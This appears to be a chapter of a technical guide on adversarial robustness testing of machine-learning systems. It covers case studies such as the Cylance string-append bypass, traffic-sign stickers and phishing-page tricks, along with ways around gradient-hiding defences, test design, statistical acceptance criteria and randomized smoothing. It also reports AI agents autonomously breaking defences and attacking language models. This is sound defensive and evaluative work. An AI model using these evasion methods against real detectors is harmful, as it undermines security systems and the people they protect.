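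Feasibility limits don't make malware detectors safe. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a detector for Android malware, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps. They transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Since they only added code, the malicious part could keep working. The attack got past both DREBIN and a hardened version that forces attackers to change more features, and it took a few minutes per app on average. The results show that a limit on the number of changed features is a poor model of an attacker who can easily add features. Their attacker had full knowledge of the detector, so the study doesn't establish how well someone with less knowledge would do.

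A gradient can still guide attacks of this kind. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, notes that attackers can optimise the features first, provided they can then build a file with those features.

In tabular data, the limits often come from links between columns. A record of network traffic might list 40 packets, an average size of 500 bytes and a total of 20,000 bytes. An attack algorithm that treats the columns as independent could lower the average to 450 and leave the rest unchanged, but no real traffic could produce that record. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that the most practical attacks on such systems are simple blind changes, which need no queries or knowledge of the model.

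The limits on what an attacker can enter depend on the entry point. A loan applicant may be unable to change the age on their identity document but able to type any age into a form that nobody checks. An attacker who can write directly to the table of features, perhaps through a careless data supplier, can even enter a record that could not occur in reality. The tester should therefore assess what an attacker can do at each entry point separately.

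### Cylance: a product that gave attackers their feedback

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found they could get most malware past it by appending certain text strings to the file. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) cites a reported success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The malware needed no rewriting, so even unsophisticated attackers could have used the method.

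Asking the five questions would have revealed the danger. Anyone could install the product and scan files on their own computer as often as they liked. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the detailed logs gave exact scores, and that patents and public talks described how the engine worked. Appending text to a program is also easy and doesn't break it. Testers who called the outside attacker "black-box" because Cylance hadn't published its model would have greatly underestimated the attacker.

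Cylance responded by removing the features that were easiest to manipulate, strengthening the model, and adding checks to the software that reads files before scoring. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use similar tricks on the remaining features. It advised users to combine the product with other layers of detection.

### Traffic signs: when model tests mislead in both directions

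Research on road signs suggested that attacks with stickers would often work on cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, a 2019 paper with that title, reported consistent success against one commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tested four recent car models from brands that sell well in the US. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera and used two substitute models to prepare the stickers. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both, so there were ten setups for each attack:

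| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Setups that worked on the cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

A tester relying on the original figures would have overestimated the danger to most of these cars. The attack with the best published figure was the only one that never worked. But the two successful setups, both involving stop signs and the same car, worked in all three runs, so the original figures were far too low for that car's stop sign recognition.

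Wang and colleagues think a design they call spatial memorization is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Because such a car stores a sign after a single detection, an attack that hides a sign has to work whenever the camera might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

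This can make a huge difference. Suppose there are five such moments, and each attack succeeds at each moment with a probability of 50%. If the moments are independent:

- The hiding attack succeeds with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%.
- The appearing attack succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

A model-only test would give 50% for both. Successive video frames aren't independent, so the true gap may be smaller, but its direction is clear. Wang and colleagues recalculated some earlier results to account for the memory, and the reported success rates of hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for white-box attackers.

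But the memory can't be the whole explanation, because all six setups also failed on a car without it, and two succeeded on a car that had it. The substitute models may have been too different from the cars' own models, which Wang and colleagues could not inspect.

The experiment could also have missed weaknesses. Wang and colleagues repeated each setup three times, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three times in about 5% of such tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too generous, because the figure counts all cars from five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands. A provider can't use these failures or the earlier successes as evidence of whether a different car is vulnerable.

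### Phishing: what real attackers did

The phishing detector mentioned at the start gives a rare view of attackers outside the laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data on phishing pages from a security company whose detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, most of which differed from anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest more closely and tried to work out how the pages had caused the uncertain results.

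*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints the study's counts for 100 pages. The most common tactics were changing the style of the company name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Another 16 pages left out the company name and 13 had no visual logo. Masking, which summaries of the study often mention, appeared on only 3. The counts, including tactics not listed here, add up to 147, so some pages used more than one tactic.

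Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that the attackers had computed gradients, but they acknowledge they can't rule it out. They also had to infer the attackers' tactics, since nobody could ask the attackers. A blurry logo, for example, might be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy. The difference matters little to the provider, because the page is hard for the detector to classify either way.

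Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar tactics in a much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected about 451,000 real phishing pages and tested seven detectors on them. Several did much worse than on the curated datasets in their original papers. Some pages had no logo, which defeats a detector that identifies the imitated company by its logo. Others exploited the steps around the model, for example by leaving out the login form that the detector looks for. A page can also delay its logo until the detector has taken its screenshot. Ji and colleagues found that optimised changes to logos worked too, so the usual attacks remain relevant alongside these simpler tricks.

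*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector with two thresholds. It blocks pages above the upper threshold, treats pages below the lower one as harmless, and queues those in between for human analysts. Queued pages are not blocked, so users could see them, and an attacker only has to get below the upper threshold. A tester who counted only pages classified as harmless would miss many successful attacks.

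People may still notice what the detector misses. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, 470 participants judged screenshots of web pages. They recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real phishing pages that had caused problems for the commercial detector. When the researchers added typos to get pages past their own detector, participants caught 85%. Three other kinds of change, such as a different background, made little difference, with participants catching 50% to 56%. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so everyday users would probably notice less. A provider who relies on human review should test the reviewers with the same altered inputs, under normal working conditions.

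### What a test limited to small perturbations would miss

A test with a small ε would have missed the weaknesses behind most of these real cases. Some of the changes are larger than ε. Moving a logo by one pixel can change some values from black to white, the maximum possible L∞ distance, even though the page looks the same to a visitor. Other changes can't be measured this way, because the usual distances compare two inputs of the same size and so give no value for a program with extra text at the end.

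Such a test also needs an original input that the system handles correctly. Criminals often make phishing pages from scratch, and the detector may be wrong about them from the start. The attack success rate excludes pages it already gets wrong. A tester can cover them by having domain experts build new inputs and reporting how many the system misses.

A small-perturbation test can also overstate the risk by counting changes that no attacker could make, such as traffic records with impossible totals or pixel patterns that no camera would pick up from a printed sticker.

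Small perturbations still matter wherever an attacker controls the exact bytes or pixels. The attack on Gmail's file-type model needed to change only 13 bytes. In the hypothetical face system, a test with an ε of 8/255 would be useful for the video upload, the partner interface and the camera feed inside the phone. Testers would learn almost nothing from it about masks in front of the camera or forged documents in the gallery.

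## Designing the test

Each entry point needs its own test plan. A tester can draw one up in seven steps:

1. Fix the version and boundary of the system. Freeze the model, its thresholds and the software around it, and state which parts the test covers. If the developer changes a defence halfway through, the earlier results describe a system that no longer exists.
2. Choose the attackers, including their goals, what they know and what they can change.
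3. Choose the attacks, and adapt them to the system's defences.
4. Set the perturbation budget and the query budget.
5. Define what counts as a failure.
6. Set a stopping rule before the first run, so that nobody can stop at the first reassuring result.
7. Record everything that someone else would need to repeat the test, including the attacks that didn't work.

Much of this advice comes from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), who wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for researchers testing their own defences. They warn against following their checklist mindlessly, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

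The query budget limits how many queries attackers can send to the system, but not how much they can compute on their own machines. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so testers shouldn't run a weaker attack to save computing time.

### Producing inputs and judging outputs

ETSI's report on security testing, numbered TR 104 066, covers three parts of the plan: how to generate test inputs, how to tell when there are enough of them, and how to decide whether an output is wrong. For generating inputs it describes four approaches:

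- Coverage-guided fuzzing changes existing inputs at random, for example by adding noise to an image, and keeps the ones that make the network behave in a new way.
- Metamorphic testing makes changes whose effect on the right answer is known. Mirroring a photograph, for instance, doesn't change who is in it.
- Differential testing gives the same input to a second system and looks for disagreements.
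- Adversarial attacks are the methods described so far, such as projected gradient descent and Square Attack.

The first three can find many ordinary faults, but random changes are a poor way to find rare ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random choice in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker would search for one directly.

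ETSI compares 20 attack techniques by the resources they require and the quality of their results. The comparison is a useful overview but not a reliable basis for choosing an attack. For example, ETSI rates the query efficiency of Square Attack as low in the comparison but high in the accompanying text. The high rating fits the published results much better.

ETSI also considers it reasonable to keep a database of adversarial examples, since they often transfer between models. Testers can then check each new version of a system for old weaknesses with little effort. But a fixed database can't contain attacks adapted to new defences, and a developer could train the model on it. ETSI warns that testers have to make sure the system doesn't simply recognise the test examples.

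An oracle is the rule for deciding whether an output is wrong. For a tiny change to a labelled image, the oracle is simple because the correct label should stay the same. ETSI lists other options for cases where nobody knows the right answer in advance. A statistical oracle gives a probability instead of a verdict. Another kind checks for numerical errors, such as a calculation that returns something other than a number.

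Differential testing can also serve as an oracle, with a second system supplying the expected answer. ETSI notes that the second system makes errors of its own. This is a particular problem for evasion because an adversarial example that transfers would fool both systems, and their agreement would count as a pass.

### Why neuron coverage is disputed

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. ETSI describes similar measures for neural networks. The simplest, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold during the test. For a finer measure, k-multisection coverage, testers divide each neuron's range of outputs during training into k sections and count how many sections the test inputs reach.

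The toy spam filter shows why high coverage is weak evidence that a model resists evasion. Its one neuron gives the ordinary message (1, 1, 1) a score of 0.1. With a threshold of 0, that message alone gives 100% neuron coverage, but an attacker can evade the filter by changing each feature by 0.11. The finer measure doesn't help much either. The adversarial message scores −0.01, as ordinary messages could too, so finding it may not increase coverage.

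ETSI concludes that testers shouldn't rely on these measures alone. It cites a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, whose title says that coverage and robustness have "limited correlation". ETSI's formula for neuron coverage also counts a neuron only if it is active for every test input. Taken literally, adding tests can lower the coverage but never raise it. The formula can measure progress only if one input is enough, as in ETSI's formula for k-multisection coverage.

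Coverage may still help testers notice that they have left out a whole type of input. ETSI recommends that testers decide when to stop by measuring robustness itself against a target set in advance. One such measure is the largest distance within which no change alters the output. For the message (1, 1, 1) in the toy filter, this is 0.1 in L∞. Calculating this distance exactly is often infeasible for large networks, and attacks can only show that it is no larger than the smallest successful change found.

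### Defences that hide gradients

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust, or because the attack can't find a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three causes of the second problem and a way around each:

- Some systems contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope. The attacker runs the real system forwards but replaces this step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
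- Some systems make random choices, so the gradient changes every time. The attacker averages it over many choices.
- In very long chains of calculations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain.

One defence, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000, so a slight change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The defence's developers designed a special white-box attack for the encoded values and combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. At an ε of about 8/255, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

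| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| The developers' white-box attack | 80% |
| Adversarial examples from a substitute model | 67% |
| White-box attack with a smooth approximation | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the defence had made the model less robust, although the developers' test suggested a large improvement. In their own paper, the substitute attack did better than the white-box attack, which was a warning sign.

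Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers thought that an attack that accounted for many random choices was computationally impossible. When the researchers averaged the gradient over such choices, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

### Attacks that don't fit the defence

By 2020, most developers of defences knew that they should use adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all had already undergone an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 defences. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how the new one differed.

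One of the 13 was a detector that added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the model's scores shifted in an unusual way. Its developers claimed it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples at an ε of 8/255. It could detect the usual attacks because projected gradient descent made the model far too confident in the wrong answer, while minimum-norm attacks stopped so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changed the result. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each image produce the same scores as an ordinary image of another class, and averaged over the noise. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of its images.

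Another defence used so much randomness that it misclassified even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could defeat it by resubmitting the same image until the system made a mistake. At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 independent attempts is about 64%. A test that submits each input once would measure only the 5%, so tests of randomised systems have to allow as many repeats as the real attacker has.

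### Too few steps and poor settings

Weak settings can hide a failure even when the type of attack is right. In its developers' tests, a defence called k-Winners-Take-All faced attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, with no repeats from other starting points. The developers claimed 50% accuracy under attack for their strongest model.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent, but it didn't work reliably because the defence made the loss jump up and down with tiny changes to the image. More steps alone would not have been enough. Accuracy fell to 0.16% when they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps.

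Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks that take little effort:

- Double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack hasn't finished.
- Start from at least ten random points within the perturbation budget, at least once, and see whether the result changes.
- Increase ε until the attack succeeds every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid gray, so accuracy above random guessing at that budget means that the attack is broken.
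- Attack a similar model without the defence. If that fails too, the fault probably lies in the attack.

A larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate, since it allows every change that the smaller budget allows. An attack with many steps should also do better than one with a single step.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack

A white-box attacker can run any attack that a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack under the same perturbation budget, the white-box test is faulty. The digit classifier that mostly withstood projected gradient descent but not Square Attack is an extreme case.

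The tester should compare the attacks input by input, because overall success rates can hide inputs that the white-box attack missed. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 200 of 1,000 inputs and a black-box attack breaks 180. The white-box attack has the higher total, as expected, but if it failed on 60 of the 180 inputs that the black-box attack broke, the white-box test missed at least 60 weaknesses, and the tester should report 260 broken inputs. The tester should then find out what those 60 inputs have in common, fix the white-box attack and run it again.

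A test that passes this check can still be wrong, because both attacks may be weak. Carlini and colleagues note that randomised defences often defeat gradient-free attacks as well. They recommend varied attacks, including one that uses only the model's predicted label, one that uses a substitute model and one that tries random noise. Running several near-copies of the same gradient attack adds little.

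### Ready-made attacks

AutoAttack, a package that Croce and Hein published in 2020, avoids some of these mistakes. It runs two versions of auto-PGD with different loss functions, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which can reveal gradient masking. Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, so a tester can't choose a bad one.

AutoAttack is a good minimum test for image classifiers, but it doesn't adapt to the defence being tested. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for an attack suited to each defence. On 10 of the 24 defences tested, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. A tester who used only AutoAttack would have overestimated the robustness of those 10 defences.

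The same attack can also be much weaker in one software library than in another. Cinà and colleagues summarise the results of AttackBench, which compared 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks and two image datasets, giving each attack the same computing budget. For each network, AttackBench combines the best results of all the attacks into one curve of robust accuracy against ε. An attack gets an optimality score of 100% if its curve matches the combined curve.

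On CIFAR-10, auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but 26% in the ART library. These scores are not success rates, but the gap is large enough that the weaker implementation could make a vulnerable model look robust. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Some implementations also had bugs, such as crashes or mixed-up label numbers. A test report should name the library and its version as well as the attack.

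Only a few attacks in AttackBench, including auto-PGD, did consistently well on both datasets. AttackBench covers only attacks that use gradients, so its ranking doesn't help a tester choose a black-box attack. A score of 100% means only that an attack matched the best of those tested, and a better one may exist.

### Testing the model and testing the whole system

A strong white-box test of the model estimates the worst case. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat robustness against white-box attackers as evidence of robustness against black-box attackers, but not the other way round.

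The white-box estimate doesn't cover faults in the surrounding software or changes to the input larger than those tested. It can also overstate the risk if that software removes the adversarial change before the model receives it. A black-box test of the whole system includes everything between the entry point and the final decision, but a failed black-box attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed white-box attack. The tester may have had a poor substitute model or too few queries, and another attacker may have a better substitute and more queries.

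With the provider's help, a tester can learn more by connecting the two tests. The tester first runs the white-box attack on the full software pipeline, including cropping, compression and any defence, rather than on the model alone. Tramèr and colleagues recommend including such steps in the gradient calculation wherever possible. The tester then submits the resulting files through the real entry point, and runs a separate attack with only the access a likely attacker would have.

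If the files work on the model but not through the entry point, something in the deployed system stops them, and the tester should find out what it is and whether an attacker could get around it. If the files work through the entry point but the attacker with limited access fails, the system's protection depends on what that attacker doesn't know. If the limited attack succeeds and the white-box attack doesn't, the tester should first suspect a fault in the white-box test. But if the limited attack used a larger budget or a different kind of change, it may have found a weakness that the white-box test wasn't designed to find.

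### How well AI agents build adaptive attacks

AI agents can read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it, so the 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" now seems too strong. The agents' results are also easy to check, because a set of adversarial images either fools the model within the budget or doesn't.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents could break defences against evasion attacks. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 exercise versions, which experts had rewritten to be easy to analyse. Each agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its original value. The agent had to get the defence running, make it possible to compute a gradient, try a one-step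 attack, and then extend it to many steps.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, respectively. It never obtained a usable gradient for 29 of the 40 defences it failed to break. Old software was a major obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. These failures reflect the agents' programming ability more than the strength of the defences.

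Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) later reported better results on the same benchmark. Their strongest group of agents broke 87% of the exercise defences and 37% of the real ones. The best single model they mention, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so agents can probably break more defences now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised white-box attacks on language models that clearly beat more than 30 existing methods.

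Testers should expect attackers to use such agents too, since the early ones cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. It seems sensible to give an agent the same access as the human testers and count every adversarial example that either finds. If the agent finds nothing, testers should look at where it got stuck before treating the failure as evidence of robustness.

### A sample plan for one entry point

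The video upload of the hypothetical face-identification system is an example of how these decisions fit together. The numbers below are invented, and a real provider would have to justify each one.

| Decision | Plan for the video upload |
| --- | --- |
| Version and boundary | A frozen copy of the upload service, frame selection, cropping, matcher, thresholds and gallery, plus human review. The document check for new customers gets its own test. |
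| Attacker | A website user who isn't in the gallery. They have the public original model and a photo of the victim, and see whether the system accepts a video and how long it takes. |
| Goal | Unlock a chosen customer's account. Unlocking any other account counts separately. |
| Test cases | 300 pairs of an attacker and a victim, all volunteers, with varied faces, cameras and lighting |
| Perturbation budget | Main test at 8/255 in L∞ on every frame, with further runs at 2, 4, 16 and 32 out of 255 and one without a limit |
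| Query budget | 6,000 uploads per pair (10 accounts with 20 uploads a day for 30 days) |
| Simple attacks | The attacker's unaltered video, the same video with random noise, and a video made from the victim's photo |
| Transfer attack | Several substitutes, including the original model, with random compression and cropping at each step |
| Query attack | A label-only attack that also uses response times, on 50 randomly chosen pairs that the transfer attack didn't break |
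| White-box comparison | Projected gradient descent on the real matcher, with the same pairs and perturbation budgets, through a copy of the cropping and shrinking steps |
| Failure | The system unlocks an account for a video that the account holder didn't submit. |
| Stopping rule | For gradient attacks, double the steps until this breaks no more than 3 further pairs out of 300. For the query attack, stop at success or after 6,000 uploads. |
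| Records | Model and software versions, gallery snapshot, attack code, libraries, settings, random seeds, and every upload with its result and response time |

With this definition of failure, testers don't have to decide whether a heavily altered face still looks like the attacker. They know who submitted each video, so they always know the right decision. The definition also counts cases in which a human reviewer wrongly unlocks the account. The report should give the matcher's errors separately, because they show how much the system depends on its reviewers.

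The simple attacks come first because if a video made from the victim's photo unlocks the account, a real attacker doesn't need to compute anything. The provider should fix that before paying for a more complicated test. The unaltered videos provide a baseline. With the error rate assumed earlier, about 18% of strangers would match someone in the gallery by accident, and without a baseline those matches would be counted as successful attacks.

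The test includes a run without a limit on ε because an attacker needs to keep the change small only if a reviewer or another check might notice it. The runs with smaller limits show how quickly the matcher's protection breaks down as ε increases, and the unlimited run shows whether the attack works at all.

A slow rejection suggests that a video came close to the threshold, so the query attack can start from a transfer example that the system rejected slowly. The test copy should reproduce these delays without making staff review every attempt. The testers should count how many uploads would have gone to review, since each review is a chance for staff to notice the attack. Reviewers should then judge the final videos, mixed with genuine ones.

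The query attack needs up to 6,000 uploads for each of 50 pairs, or 300,000 in total. If each upload takes a second, that is about three and a half days on one copy of the system, not counting the simulated review delays. Running the attack on all 300 pairs would take up to six times as long. Because the 50 pairs are a random sample of those the transfer attack failed to break, the tester can estimate the combined success rate of the two attacks. If the transfer attack breaks 60 of the 300 pairs and the query attack breaks 10 of the 50, the query attack would probably break about 48 of the remaining 240. The combined success rate would be about 108 out of 300, or 36%.

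Finally, the testers compare the gray-box and white-box results pair by pair at each ε. If an upload unlocks the victim's account where the white-box attack found nothing, they must explain why before reporting the white-box result as a worst case. For example, the copy of the cropping step may differ from the real one, or the gradient attack may need more starting points.

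## Turning test results into a pass or a fail

A test like the one planned for the video upload produces hundreds of results, and someone has to decide whether they are good enough. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends on the application, and the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number. Providers therefore have to set and justify their own acceptance criterion, the threshold that separates a pass from a fail. They need to do this before the test, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a threshold that the system meets.

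### Success curves

Suppose the company with the face-identification system runs its gray-box attacks on all 300 pairs of attacker and victim. In this invented example, the table shows the share of pairs for which the attacker unlocked the victim's account:

| Perturbation budget (L∞) | 1 upload | 60 uploads | 600 uploads | 6,000 uploads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
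| 4/255 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 8/255 | 4% | 7% | 18% | 31% |
| 16/255 | 13% | 22% | 44% | 60% |
| No limit | 52% | 63% | 81% | 90% |

Each row shows how the success rate changes with the query budget, and each column shows how it changes with the perturbation budget. A report that gave only one cell could put the success rate at 4% or 31% for the same system and ε, depending on the query budget. The acceptance criterion should therefore specify the cell it applies to, and the provider should choose that cell based on what a real attacker could do. Here, a website user with ten accounts could make 6,000 uploads in a month.

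The other cells show how much margin the system has. With 6,000 uploads, the success rate rises from 9% at 4/255 to 60% at 16/255. If the company passed the system on its result at 4/255, an attacker who could use larger changes would succeed far more often than the report suggests.

Testers can fill a whole row from one long run if they record which upload the attack first succeeded on for each pair. The left-hand figures may then be a little low, because an attack tuned for 6,000 uploads may start more slowly than one tuned for 60. Running the short attack separately is worthwhile if the criterion depends on those figures.

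### Combining several attacks

Suppose a tester tries five types of attack. Four never succeed, and the fifth succeeds on 40% of inputs. The average success rate is 8%, but an attacker who finds out which attack works can use it alone and succeed 40% of the time. The average is also easy to manipulate, since adding five more attacks that never succeed would lower it to 4%.

The international standard *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) gives a similar example involving fakes such as masks or artificial fingerprints. One system detects nine out of ten types of fake every time but always misses the tenth, so it detects 90% on average. Another detects 85% of every type. The first system is less secure despite its better average, because attackers who learn about the tenth type can always get in with it. It would be the better system only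 if something else stopped attackers from using that type.

The highest success rate of any single attack can understate the share of accounts at risk, because different attacks may work on different inputs. Suppose a transfer attack breaks 40 of the 300 pairs, a query attack breaks 30, and a video made from the victim's photo breaks 20. The highest rate is 13%, which is the share of accounts at risk only if those 40 pairs include all the pairs the other two attacks broke. If the three attacks all broke different pairs, 90 accounts are at risk, or 30%.

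A tester should count an input as failed if any attack succeeds on it, which requires recording the result of every attack on every input.

The rule assumes that an attacker can try one attack after another. If the system allows only one attempt, the attacker has to guess which attack will work on a particular victim, and the highest success rate of any single attack may be the better estimate. If the system allows more queries, all the attempts combined must still fit within the query budget.

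### What zero successes can show

If an attack succeeds on a share p of all inputs, the chance that it fails on n independent inputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three. A lower level of confidence gives a lower bound. At 80%, the 3 becomes 1.61.

| Independent trials, no successes | 95% upper bound | 80% upper bound |
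| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A tester who found no successes in 50 trials can't rule out a success rate of 5%. The true rate can also be well above the observed rate when some attacks succeed. If a query attack breaks 10 of 50 pairs, the observed rate is 20%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 32%.

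The trials have to be independent, but often they aren't. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login and identity-check technology, uses this method for accidental matches between strangers. In its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a test with 25 people yields 300 comparisons, since everyone can be compared with everyone else. If there are no false matches, the bound is 1.61/300, or 0.54%. But each person appears in 24 of those comparisons, so they contain less information than 300 comparisons between 600 different people would, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. When there are errors, FIDO labs estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the people and their results, which accounts for some of this dependence.

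The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test, so three hundred videos of young volunteers in a bright office provide little evidence about older customers at night.

More fundamentally, **the bound covers only the attack that the tester ran**. It can't extend to other attacks because testers can't sample at random from all the attacks people might invent, as they can from a population of inputs. Running the same attack on 3,000 inputs instead of 300 lowers the bound from 1% to 0.1%, but it doesn't make a better attack any less likely. For instance, testers could not have predicted from any number of extra trials with the old attacks how completely Carlini and Wagner would break defensive distillation.

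Biometric testers have the same problem. ISO/IEC points out that the age, thickness, moisture and mixture of the material all affect whether a fake fingerprint works, so there are easily tens of thousands of types of fake. A proper statistical test would need hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results still wouldn't apply to a new material.

A result of 0 out of 300 therefore supports a statement such as "With 95% confidence, this attack, with at most 6,000 uploads and an ε of 8/255, succeeds on no more than about 1% of pairs like those tested." It doesn't show that the system is 99% secure. ETSI likewise defines a passed test as one that detected no vulnerability. Once a test has a few hundred inputs, extra money is usually better spent on different attacks than on more inputs.

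### Choosing a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to start from how much harm the company can tolerate. Suppose it expects 100 competent attempts on customer accounts a year and decides that it can tolerate at most two takeovers. Attacks must then succeed no more than 2% of the time. The expected number of attempts and the tolerable number of takeovers are both debatable, but an assessor can challenge them more easily if the company writes them down instead of giving only the 2%.

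The next decision is how many successes to allow in the test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 2%, the company could use any of these plans:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |

All three plans protect customers about equally well, since a system with a true rate above 2% has at most a 5% chance of passing. A good system is more likely to pass under the larger plans, but even one with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, will probably fail. A provider who wants to pass comfortably therefore needs a much lower rate. With a true rate of 0.2%, the chance of passing the smallest test is about 74%.

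The company has to commit to one plan in advance. If it started with 149 trials, saw one success, and then extended the test to 236, it would have a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

If a single successful attack would be disastrous, or if one adversarial example works against every customer, the provider may decide to fail the system if any attack succeeds, rather than set a maximum success rate. Passing the test still can't show that the risk is zero, but this rule prevents anyone from dismissing a known successful attack as part of an acceptable 2% success rate.

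The criterion also needs a limit on how often the system rejects honest users.

### Proofs of robustness

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, but for some systems it is possible to prove that no attack within a given budget can work. **Randomized smoothing** makes such a proof possible by changing how the system reaches its decision. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label.

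Suppose the model gives label A to at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and any other label to at most a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the smoothed system's answer. R is called the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations: 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

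The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a label with a large majority in one must still have a majority in the other.

The toy spam filter lets us compare the certified radius with the true distance to the decision boundary. The message (1, 1, 1) has a score of 0.1, so its straight-line distance to the boundary is 0.1 divided by √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.162. With σ = 0.2, the filter blocks about 79% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.79) is about 0.81, so the certified radius is 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.162, which equals the true distance. For a deep network, the certified radius is usually smaller.

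Certified radii for images are small. If σ = 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies get the right label, the radius is 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value by 163 brightness steps, or change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by only 0.4 of a step each. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 size of up to 12.2, about 19 times the certified radius.

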